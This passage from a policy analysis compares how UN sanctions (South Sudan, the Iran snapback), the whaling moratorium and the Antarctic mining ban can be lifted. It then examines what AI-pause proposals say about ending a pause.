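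The Council most recently extended the South Sudan sanctions on 29 May 2026, when it adopted Resolution 2821, which keeps them in force until 31 May 2027. Bahrain, Colombia, Denmark, France, Greece, Latvia, Panama, the United Kingdom and the United States voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Renews Sanctions on South Sudan for One Year* (2026). China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Russia and Somalia abstained. Half of the elected members had been replaced since the previous renewal, but the vote was again nine in favour and none against.

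The South Sudan embargo combines the two approaches that members argued over in 2000. It has an end date, and since 2021 it has also had five benchmarks for easing or lifting it, including a unified army, the disarmament of former fighters and proper control of weapons stockpiles. In April 2026 the secretary-general reported no progress on the benchmarks and some serious reversals. But the three African members argued that the embargo was holding up the creation of the unified army, one of the benchmarks. China said it limited the government's ability to protect civilians. Supporters of the embargo feared that more weapons would make the war worse. Security Council Report's *South Sudan Sanctions* (2026) describes an expert panel's finding that the army had carried out offensives using armoured vehicles bought in violation of the embargo.

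The close vote also affects what the Council can change. Britain, supported by other European members, wanted the sanctions committee and the experts to examine smuggling networks and natural resource revenue more closely. China and Russia objected that this would open the whole text to discussion. The United States, which drafted the resolution, left out the British proposals and made only small changes to the text on benchmarks. When losing one vote would defeat a resolution, its sponsor has good reason to renew the old terms and leave improvements for another year.

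Russia or China could have ended the sanctions with a veto, as Russia did over Mali. Russia's delegate complained that the sanctions were hampering the political process, but asked for a "significant easing" rather than an immediate end. A veto would also have made one country responsible for lifting an arms embargo while South Sudan was moving back towards civil war. By abstaining, both could side with the African members without taking that responsibility.

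A sunset clause gives the elected members much more influence than they have over an open-ended measure. Any one of the six that voted for the renewal could have ended the sanctions by abstaining, which would have had no effect on an embargo with no end date.

Denmark, Greece and Panama leave the Council at the end of 2026, along with Pakistan and Somalia, which abstained. If no continuing member changes its position, the sanctions will expire on 31 May 2027 unless at least three of the five new members vote to renew them.

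## The Iran nuclear sanctions and the snapback, 2015 to 2026

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. It demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, and imposed an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on nuclear and missile trade. None of the sanctions had an end date. The Council promised to end them once it determined that Iran had fully complied, so a permanent member could veto that finding, as it could for Iraq.

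By 2015 Iran was ready to accept limits on its nuclear programme in return for an end to the sanctions. It needed the agreement of the United States, which could have kept the sanctions in force with a reverse veto. Western governments worried that if the Council lifted the sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto any attempt to reimpose them.

On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Six days later the Security Council unanimously endorsed it in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Russia and China could not block the resolution's procedure for restoring the sanctions, known as the snapback.

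### How the snapback worked

Paragraphs 7 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* set out the procedure:

1. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would report that Iran had carried out its first commitments, and the six sanctions resolutions would then end. This happened on 16 January 2016.
2. Any state in the deal could later complain to the Council that it believed another was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
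3. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
4. If the Council did not adopt that draft, all six resolutions would apply again after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decided otherwise.
5. The complaining state could stop the process within the thirty days by telling the Council that the issue was resolved.

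The draft in the third step would have kept the sanctions lifted, but like any other resolution it needed nine votes and no veto. All five permanent members were parties to the deal, so any of them could complain and then veto the draft. Germany could complain too, but it had no veto and would have needed others to defeat the draft. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls the permanent members' power a reverse veto, but uses the term differently from Caron.

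Resolution 2231 also had a sunset clause, paragraph 8, which would end the whole resolution on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. After that, restoring the old sanctions would require a new resolution, and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. But a snapback before that date would cancel the expiry, and the restored sanctions would have no end date, as before 2015.

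The Council tried to reassure companies that might trade with Iran in the meantime by providing that restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts they had already signed. This protection was weak because it covered a contract only if the work was also consistent with the old sanctions resolutions.

### Galbraith's analysis of the trigger

Galbraith, writing in 2015, thought Resolution 2231 was the first to let individual states activate a trigger termination. Galbraith divides any such clause into three parts: who can activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long the measure takes to end afterwards. Under Resolution 2231, any state in the deal could activate the clause if it believed another was seriously failing to perform, and the delay was thirty days. The Council could change each part, for example by requiring two permanent members or a majority of the Council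 to act together, or by setting a delay of anywhere from zero to several years.

The Iran deal is good evidence for Galbraith's argument that members accept a measure more readily if they can get out of it. Here the measure was the lifting of sanctions. The governments most worried about Iran insisted on the snapback so that they would not have to rely on future Council votes to restore sanctions. The snapback also helped them at home. Galbraith quotes President Obama's assurance to the American public that "America can trigger snapback on our own".

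She prefers triggers to sunset clauses for members with doubts about a measure, because a trigger can be used at any time and gives its holders influence while the measure lasts. The Council used both in Resolution 2231. In effect, the Western governments got a trigger that any one of them could use alone, while Iran, Russia and China got a date when the threat would end.

She thinks Resolution 2231 guards against arbitrary use well enough to be lawful, though "with little room to spare". A single state could start the snapback, and it needed only a good-faith belief that Iran was breaking the deal. If the belief was plainly not in good faith, she reasons, other states could treat the sanctions relief as still in force and refuse to apply the old sanctions. That limit is sensible, but it leaves each government to judge whether the complaining state acted in good faith.

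Galbraith thought the low threshold was justified in this case because there might have been no deal without it, but she recommends higher thresholds for most future resolutions. She points out that who can trigger a clause, the standard they must meet and the waiting period can offset each other. A clause that gives the secretary-general wide discretion and takes effect in a week might be about as easy to use as one that requires two permanent members, a specific standard and a two-month wait. Governments might still regard the secretary-general's decision as more legitimate.

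She also argues that even a trigger held by single states is usually fairer than the reverse veto, which a permanent member can use at once and for any reason. This is convincing for a clause that ends sanctions, but the Iran clause ended relief from sanctions. Afterwards, a permanent member could keep the restored sanctions in force for any reason. One state could end the relief with a complaint and a veto, but restoring it required the consent of all five permanent members.

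The Council stated in paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231 that the deal's provisions should not set precedents for any other state. It does not seem to have used a similar trigger since, although Galbraith expected the resolution to serve as a model.

### Ten years with the threat in reserve

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. About a year later Iran began exceeding the deal's limits, at first by small amounts. In November 2019 the IAEA reported that Iran had 372 kilograms of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300. The snapback was poorly suited to a breach of this size, because it would have restored every UN sanction at once, and Iran had said that it would then stop observing the deal. Galbraith had predicted that states would hesitate to use such triggers, partly because of the political damage.

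In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use the snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, including France and the United Kingdom, mostly because the United States had left the deal. The Council's president declined to act on the US complaint, and the Council never voted. The United States announced in September that the sanctions were back, but hardly any other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

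The American attempt exposed a weakness in the resolution, which set out what would follow a participant's complaint but not who would decide whether the complaining state was a participant. Iran's mission to the UN later cited the episode as a precedent against the European complaint of 2025. The comparison is weak on the question of participant status, since France, Germany and the United Kingdom had never left the deal.

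### The complaint of August 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, when their UN representatives forwarded a letter from the three foreign ministers listing Iran's breaches (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). By May 2025 Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 409 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the amount from which a country might be able to make a nuclear explosive, and the ministers counted more than nine such quantities in the 60 percent stock alone. Iran had also stopped letting inspectors monitor its compliance with the deal.

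In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. The three European governments then offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran let the inspectors return, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA in Cairo. France said this was not enough, because Iran had not shown where the uranium was. Iran's foreign minister said he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart two days before the Council's final vote, and blamed American pressure for its failure.

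The expiry date partly explains why the three governments acted when they did. The process took thirty days, so a complaint made much after mid-September would have come too late. The governments had held off on triggering snapback for more than six years while Iran's breaches grew. In the last weeks they could trigger it, agree on an extension, or lose the option permanently.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required draft to a vote on 19 September. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for talks. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to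 Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that this draft also got four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. Several members objected that Iran would not have to do anything specific in return.

The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September, which was 8 p.m. in New York, so some governments date their return to the 27th and others to the 28th.

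France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against both drafts, but their vetoes made no difference because each draft was five votes short of the nine it needed. Six elected members (Denmark, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia) also voted no rather than abstaining.

Some of the higher thresholds that Galbraith had in mind would therefore have given the same result. Two permanent members, France and the United Kingdom, made the complaint together, and nine of the fifteen Council members opposed continued relief. Caron's threshold of twelve would have changed the outcome, because even with both abstainers, only eleven members could have voted to restore the sanctions. This comparison assumes that members would have voted the same way under another rule, but some may have found it easier to vote no because they expected three vetoes to settle the result.

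### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

Russia, China and Iran say that the sanctions never came back. Russia gave the UN its reasons the day after the complaint (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 29 August 2025*). On the date Resolution 2231 was set to expire, diplomats from the three countries announced that it had ended and that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*).

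The disagreement is over whether the August complaint was valid. If it was, the snapback cancelled the expiry date and the sanctions are in force. Otherwise, the sanctions have not been in force since 2016, and only a new resolution could restore them after 18 October 2025.

The most serious objection, raised by Russia, is that the European governments skipped the deal's own procedure for disputes. A state with a complaint was supposed to take it first to a joint commission of the participants, which had fifteen days to resolve it. Foreign ministers or an advisory board could then take another fifteen days, and the commission five more to consider the board's opinion. The European governments reply that they started the procedure on 14 January 2020, that the deal's coordinator acknowledged this the same day, and that the commission met on 26 February after the participants had agreed to take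 more time.

Russia and Sedehi both say that the commission never met to consider the complaint. The commission did meet in February, since the European letter quotes the coordinator's statement on that meeting. The remaining dispute is whether the meeting was part of the formal procedure. The later steps, including the advisory board stage, apparently never took place.

Britain answered in the Council that a participant only has to notify the Council of an issue that the participant believes to be significant non-performance. The text of Resolution 2231 supports this. Paragraph 11 mentions no earlier steps, and in paragraph 10 the Council merely "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, and Galbraith assumed in 2015 that a state would use the dispute procedure before complaining. Sedehi adds that the European governments had once made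 the same argument against Iran, which had cut back its commitments without exhausting the procedure.

Still, the deal asks a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. This wording better supports accepting a long record of failed negotiations than voiding a complaint over one missed step.

Russia, China and Iran also argue that a state can't use the remedies in an agreement it has broken, a principle international lawyers call the clean hands doctrine. They say the European governments never delivered the trade that Iran had been promised, and kept some of their own sanctions after October 2023, when the deal required those sanctions to end. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has been cautious about the doctrine and has generally not accepted it, and suggests that the argument would be better framed around reciprocity and good faith.

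Reciprocity counts against Iran too, because it had exceeded the uranium limit four years before the European governments kept those sanctions. A strict reciprocity rule would also have made the snapback unusable in any serious dispute, since by then each side usually accuses the other of a breach.

Iran's charge of bad faith over the September talks is harder to assess, because the two sides describe those talks differently. The charge is also only partly relevant, because Galbraith's test is whether the complaining states sincerely believed that Iran was failing to meet its commitments. Iran's uranium stock makes it hard to doubt that they did.

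Iran's mission argued that the two September votes showed there was no consensus on whether the complaint was valid. That is true, but under paragraph 12 a divided Council brings the sanctions back. On balance, the European governments have the better case, though the unfinished dispute procedure is its weakest part.

No institution can make Russia and China accept that conclusion. The UN Secretariat accepted that the sanctions had returned and put the old sanctions list back on its website. Russia replied that the Secretariat had no right to take sides in a dispute between Council members. The General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, and no state could veto the request, but the opinion would not be binding.

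### How Russia and China block the monitoring

The snapback also revived the sanctions committee the Council had created in 2006 in Resolution 1737. Like the Iraq committee, it decides by consensus. A proposal passes if no member objects within ten days, and according to Sedehi, members must agree even on the agenda of each meeting. Russia and China have used this rule to stop the committee from sending its quarterly reports to the Council or adding names to the sanctions list. They have also kept the Council from agreeing on its chair.

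Russia and China apparently did not object when the committee eased the sanctions. In UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), the American delegate says that the committee approved several requests for exemptions. In June, Russia's delegate said Russia would not allow the committee to take any decision "imposing restrictions on member states", according to UN Transcripts.

The two governments could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, because setting the agenda is a procedural matter, which no member can veto. On 12 March 2026, two weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Russia forced a vote on whether to hold such a discussion and lost by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions (The Express Tribune, 2026). A second vote on 9 June had the same result, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate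 Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

In March the American delegate argued that Russia and China's objections to the committee's report showed that the committee existed. The argument is weak, because a government can object to the work of a body it considers unlawful.

At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could function. This would have given the Council some information without a panel of experts, but Russia already accuses the Secretariat of acting unlawfully over Iran and would probably not accept its reports.

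The dispute over the Iran sanctions also delayed the appointment of chairs for committees overseeing sanctions whose validity nobody disputes, because the Council normally agrees on all its committee chairs together. Russia complained in June that the European members would not agree to a list of chairs unless it included the Iran committee, while Denmark blamed the members that opposed a chair for that committee. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the Council still had no agreed committee leaders for 2026.

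The IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council in September for the first time in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The Iran committee, which would normally follow up on sanctions violations, still had no chair (The National, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

A week later, on 17 September, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate. The veto had little immediate effect, because the panel had never started work. The secretary-general had proposed eight candidates. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the committee had to appoint the experts by consensus and could not agree on any. Before the veto, the two governments had to keep blocking candidates to stop the panel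 from starting work, but now any new panel needs a new resolution.

American diplomats said Russia and China feared what the experts would find. They accused Russia of buying Iranian missiles and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. The restored sanctions forbid both. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, replied that the draft had no legal basis because the snapback had been illegal. The Associated Press reports both explanations, and both could be true. Russia has held this legal position since August 2025, and it also has arms dealings that a panel would want to examine.

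After the veto, France said it would study other ways to ensure that states applied the sanctions. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). One model was the team that eleven countries had set up to monitor sanctions on North Korea. Such a team can publish what its members know, but Russia and China have no obligation to help it.

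The two sides had not changed their positions by 7 December, when the Council discussed the secretary-general's latest report on Resolution 2231, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said that the report was unlawful because the resolution had expired, and thanked Russia and China for opposing the meeting, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026). In the European view, the resolution is still partly in force, because the snapback cancelled only some of its paragraphs, including the one that set the expiry date.

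### Who could lift the restored sanctions

The restored sanctions have no end date, so France, the United Kingdom and the United States can each keep them in force with a reverse veto. Russia and China can't end the sanctions, but they can prevent the committee from enforcing them. The sanctions will therefore probably remain formally in force while states decide for themselves whether to apply them. Sedehi expects many states to cite the legal dispute as a reason not to.

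Even without the three Western vetoes, a resolution to lift the sanctions would need nine votes, and nothing suggests that nine members currently favour relief without a new agreement. The September 2025 draft to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes. In 2026, only Pakistan and Somalia joined Russia and China in declining to back the meetings on the committee, though those votes were procedural and so are weaker evidence of what members want.

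The United States and Iran came closer to such an agreement in June 2026, when they announced a memorandum of understanding on 14 June and signed it three days later. According to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), the memorandum declared the war over and began sixty days of nuclear talks, during which Washington would let Iran sell oil. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran deal within reach* noted that the two sides could extend the talks.

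As part of a final deal, the United States would end "all types of sanctions" on Iran, according to a clause quoted in Steptoe's *US provides temporary Iran sanctions relief with the potential for more*. The clause covers the Security Council's resolutions as well as American sanctions. In the text that Iranian state media published, the Council would also endorse the final deal in a binding resolution.

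The United States could not carry out the UN part of this promise alone. It could propose a resolution, but either France or the United Kingdom could veto it. Those two countries had restored the sanctions nine months earlier and had not signed the memorandum. In 2015, by contrast, both had helped negotiate the deal, so by agreeing to it they also agreed to UN sanctions relief.

France and Britain seem unlikely to veto an agreement that ended a war. Delay is more plausible. In 2003 France held up the end of the Libya sanctions to get more compensation. Both governments now want Iran to account for its missing uranium and let inspectors return, and they could ask for stricter terms than Washington had negotiated. Iran might not mind a delay very much, since the UN sanctions do not ban its oil exports and the American ones do most of the economic damage.

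Russia and China would presumably support relief, but a resolution ending the sanctions would imply that the sanctions had returned. The drafters could probably avoid this, for example by ending the old resolutions without saying whether they were in force. A second snapback would be harder to agree on. The Western members would want one for the same reason as in 2015, but Russia and China believe that three states misused the first. Russia and China could insist that more states be required to trigger it, or that an outside body decide whether a complaint is valid.

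By mid-September none of this had reached a vote. The Associated Press described the war as a stalemate, and the American government was trying to cut Iran off from its remaining trading partners.

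## Whaling and Antarctic mining: two bans that bind their own members

Iran has no vote on lifting the UN sanctions against it, and Iraq had none on lifting the 1990 embargo. The states that keep sanctions in force may lose some trade, but most of the burden falls on the target. A moratorium restrains the states that agreed to it, as an AI pause would. Each member gives something up while the ban lasts and has a vote on ending it. Because the ban rests on a treaty, members may also be able to leave lawfully, whereas no state can lawfully opt out of a binding Council decision.

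The whaling moratorium of 1982 and the Antarctic mining ban of 1991 bind their own members, and each has written rules for lifting the ban. Neither has an end date like those the Security Council gave many sanctions after 2000, and both are still in force.

### How a reviewable pause on whaling became permanent

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) runs a treaty that whaling states drew up to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry" (Centre for International Law, *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946). A Schedule attached to the treaty sets catch limits. Most IWC decisions need a simple majority, but changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the members voting, according to the treaty text on govinfo, the US government's document service.

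In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted for the moratorium by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The moratorium would have failed if two of the abstainers had voted no. The new paragraph 10(e), printed in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule*, set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, "and thereafter". The IWC would keep the paragraph under review, assess its effects on whale stocks by 1990, and then "consider modification of this provision" (full wording quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010).

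The IWC had therefore promised only to consider new limits. If members could not agree, the limits stayed at zero, much as the ban on sales to Iraq survived each sixty-day review. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1998) shows that members made no change to the zero limits that year, so the IWC only had to put the next season's dates in the catch tables.

The three-quarters rule protected whaling states before 1982 because just over a quarter of the votes could stop a ban, and afterwards the same share could keep the ban in place. In 2006 members declared by 33 votes to 32 that the moratorium was no longer necessary, but changing the Schedule would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing catches from abundant stocks and making the Schedule easier to change. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, so by then the moratorium would have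 survived a simple majority vote too.

### Why the scientists' catch procedure did not reopen whaling

The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons for the 1982 decision. Scientists lacked the information they needed to set safe catch limits, and governments had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Research could help fill the gaps in information but not settle the disagreement between governments.

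The scientific review ran well past 1990 because the IWC's Scientific Committee examined whales stock by stock. The stocks differed enormously. In 1990 the committee estimated the Antarctic minke population at about 760,000, while blue whales there were still at a tiny fraction of their original number.

The committee also developed the Revised Management Procedure for setting catch limits. It needs only catch records and survey estimates of whale numbers, whereas the old rules required biological data that scientists often did not have. The limit is lower when the estimates are less certain, and no whales may be taken from a stock below 54 percent of its size before whaling began. Scientists tested rival versions on simulated whale populations over a hundred years of hunting, with errors deliberately added to the catch records and surveys.

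In 1992 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) accepted a draft specification of a procedure for setting catch limits (IWC, *Resolution 1994-5*, 1994). In 1993 it declined to adopt the finished procedure, and the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest that the commission had ignored unanimous scientific advice. The IWC endorsed the procedure in 1994 but still did not use it. The IWC (1999) explained that members would not consider limits above zero until they had completed other work, including a system of inspectors and observers.

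This was a reasonable condition. In 1993 Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had killed tens of thousands of whales without reporting them, and a catch limit does little if nobody can check the catch. But members had not agreed on which inspection system would be adequate. They argued over who would pay for it and whether it should also cover whaling for research, and the talks stalled in 2006. Some governments, such as Australia's, opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so they had little reason to help reach an agreement.

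In 1994 the IWC added a second ban, which prohibits commercial whaling in a Southern Ocean Sanctuary around Antarctica whatever the condition of the stocks (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments to the Schedule*, 1994). Reopening the Antarctic to commercial whaling would therefore take a three-quarters vote to change both the sanctuary and the moratorium.

### How Norway, Iceland and Japan got out

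A government can opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting within ninety days of being notified. The other governments then get more time to object, and the change binds only those that have not objected. In a letter reproduced by the Marine Mammal Commission, the Soviet commissioner used this procedure against an earlier limit on sperm whaling, which the Soviet Union considered "invalid for itself".

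Norway objected to the moratorium and never withdrew the objection. It stopped commercial whaling after the 1987 season but resumed in 1993, as the treaty allowed.

Japan also objected, but the United States threatened to cut Japanese fishing rights in American waters. Japan withdrew the objection and had stopped commercial whaling by 1988. It could not object again, because the time limit had passed. It kept hunting under a treaty article that lets governments license whaling for research, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. It also asked repeatedly for a small commercial quota for its coastal towns. One of the requests the commission refused was for fifty minke whales (International Whaling Commission, 2000).

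Japan left the treaty on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It now whales only in its own waters. Conservationists got the end to Japan's Antarctic hunt that they had wanted for decades, but the IWC lost what control it had over Japanese whaling.

Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it too was bound. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation stating that it did not accept the moratorium. Members disputed whether a state could leave and return on better terms, but voted 19 to 18 to accept Iceland. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

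Most IWC members have no whaling industry and lose almost nothing by keeping the ban. For the few that wanted to whale, the moratorium came to resemble sanctions, except that they could leave the IWC.

### From a mining treaty to a mining ban

The Antarctic ban began as an attempt to regulate mining. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty gives voting rights to "consultative parties", the original signatories and later members that do substantial research there. Between 1982 and 1988 they negotiated a minerals convention. Its text, as quoted in *New Trends in the Protection of the Antarctic Environment* (1992), barred mining until members judged, from an assessment of the likely effects, that the work would not significantly harm air, water or wildlife. Members also had to be satisfied that the technology for safe operations existed.

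The convention could not take effect unless every state with a territorial claim in Antarctica joined. In 1989 Australia and France, both claimants, refused. *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty 30th anniversary* (Dodds, 2021) attributes their refusal to environmental, financial and electoral motives. Green candidates had just done well in Tasmania, and Australia's mining industry did not want strict international rules to set a precedent. The two governments wanted to ban mining altogether, while Britain, Norway and the United States defended the convention.

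By April 1991 the parties had drafted a protocol that included a ban, and they signed the final text in Madrid on 4 October.

### What it takes to lift the mining ban

Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The rules for changing this are in Article 25, as set out in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991):

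1. The consultative parties can amend the Protocol at any time if they all agree and all ratify the change.
2. Once the Protocol has been in force for fifty years, on 14 January 2048, any consultative party can call a review conference.
3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, including three quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least twenty of the 26.
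4. The amendment takes effect once three quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.
5. An amendment to the mining ban must include a binding legal regime, with an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions.
6. If the amendment has not taken effect three years after the conference adopts it, any party can give notice that it is leaving the Protocol. It is free two years later.

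The mining ban continues after 2048 if nobody calls a conference, or if a conference adopts nothing. The Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* says the ban will remain in force indefinitely unless the parties amend it. People often mistake 2048 for an expiry date, and the Los Angeles Times' *31 Nations Sign Pact to Protect Antarctica* (1991) described a ban "for the next 50 years".

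Until 2048, any consultative party can block a change to the Antarctic mining ban. After that, the voting rule for adopting a change is looser, but each of the 26 states that were consultative parties when the ban was adopted can still block a change by not ratifying it. Those 26 include all five permanent members of the Security Council.

### The American objection of June 1991

The April draft was due for adoption in June. The United States held it up, although the other 25 voting members were ready to sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*. The chief US delegate, Curtis Bohlen, had stressed in the spring that future generations could change the ban. "It is not a permanent ban", he said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Antarctic Mining Ban Gains Ground*.

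The clearest contemporary account of the US objection is an opponent's article in an Australian campaigning weekly, *U.S. targets last wilderness* (Sorensen, 1991). It reported that the United States would not accept a text that gave every signatory a veto over mining, and wanted any country to be able to leave on two years' notice. Official statements are vaguer but consistent with this. The British minister Tristan Garel-Jones told Parliament that the parties had failed to agree on the review article and that the United States wanted more time to consider "the amendment procedure for any minerals ban" (Hansard, 1991).

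On 3 July President Bush announced that the United States would sign. He said an alternative to the American proposal met his government's concerns "without foreclosing the options of future generations" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

The final text still requires all 26 states to ratify an amendment, so one state can stop it from taking effect. But the United States got a way around this veto, so one state can't hold the others to the ban forever once a conference has voted to lift it.

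Leaving is much harder than Sorensen feared. Even after fifty years, no country can leave unless at least twenty of the 26 first vote for an amendment, so any seven of them can block withdrawal. This resembles Caron's twelve-vote clause for the Security Council. Even if a conference voted on the first possible day, no country could leave under this rule before 2053.

The right to leave also gives a lone holdout a reason to ratify. A state that left would no longer be bound by any of the Protocol, including its rules on waste and wildlife, and the new mining regime would not be in force either. A state that held out to protect Antarctica might therefore get unregulated mining instead of regulated mining.

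### The two bans compared

| | Whaling moratorium | Antarctic mining ban |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to change it | Three quarters of members voting | Unanimity before 2048; afterwards twenty of the 26 states to adopt and all 26 to ratify |
| Review | Assessment due by 1990 | Conference from 2048, if a consultative party asks for one |
| Standard of proof | "Best scientific advice", with no stated test | A binding mining regime with its own agreed test |
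| Exit | Objection at the start, or leaving the treaty | Only after an adopted amendment has stalled for three years |

On paper, the whaling ban is easier to lift than the mining ban, but its review clause doesn't define success. The scientists produced a numerical test, though members had never agreed that passing it would be enough to lift the ban. The Antarctic negotiators avoided that ambiguity, but states that want to mine must first negotiate a complete set of rules. Dodds expects this would almost inevitably mean reopening the abandoned minerals convention.

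The whaling ban is also much easier to leave, and Norway, Iceland and Japan, which had whaling industries to protect, have done so. No party has left the Madrid Protocol, but there was no mining in Antarctica to stop, so this doesn't show that the Protocol's tighter rules work better. Gore, then a US senator, quoted a congressional research office's finding that Antarctica had no known mineral deposits of commercial value.

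### The case for making a ban hard to lift

Supporters of such bans argue that ending one too soon is the worse mistake, because it may cause damage nobody can repair, whereas keeping one too long delays some income. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, which campaigned for the Protocol, says no one could mine in Antarctica without causing irreversible damage, according to Maritime Professional.

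The 1988 minerals convention set standards that some thought nearly impossible to meet, but environmentalists still opposed it. They feared that mining would follow once a procedure for allowing it existed, according to Anderson in *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining*. Companies also have a reason to prospect and lobby when a ban seems likely to end, and their interest can fade if it seems permanent.

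The history of whaling supports some of this caution. For decades before 1982, the IWC set limits too high to protect the largest whales, under pressure from an industry that needed the catch. Its membership also changed, from 14 governments in 1972 to a 1982 meeting where 37 voted or abstained. Both sides recruited allies, and under a simple majority rule, a few new members could have reopened whaling or banned it again.

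But a high threshold protects a ban only while the states it restrains remain bound by it. Norway and Japan now set their own catch limits, using versions of the procedure that the IWC endorsed in 1994 but has never applied to commercial whaling.

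## What proposals for an international AI pause say about ending it

The whaling and Antarctic bans both came with written rules for lifting them. Most proposals for an AI pause come from campaigners and research institutes and give far more detail on how a pause would work than on how it would end.

### From six months to no end date

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explained that the request did not cover all AI research or products already on the market. The letter asked for a pause of "at least six months" (Aguirre, *The Pause Letter*, 2024) but did not name anyone to decide whether the pause should continue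 after that.

More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but the companies kept training, so nobody had to decide whether to end the pause. The letter's organizer, Max Tegmark, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop. When the six months ran out, the institute called for regulation instead in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

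The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, had no end date. The institute and tens of thousands of signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They did not want the prohibition lifted until there was a "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it.

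The statement sets these conditions without specifying who would judge whether scientists agree, or which country's public has to approve. A third of the field could probably prevent a "broad" consensus, though one skeptic could not. The conditions are also only a minimum, so a government could accept that both had been met and still refuse to lift the ban. A one-sentence statement can't be expected to include a voting rule, but a treaty based on it would need one. A commenter on the forum post *Is pausing AI possible?* wanted every argument for a pause to include its "resume" conditions, but doubted that research on making AI safe has a clear finishing point.

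*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, begins with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the proposed treaty. Two later phases cover international coordination and the safe development of much more powerful AI. If the moratorium expires automatically after twenty years, states that want to extend it would need a new agreement.

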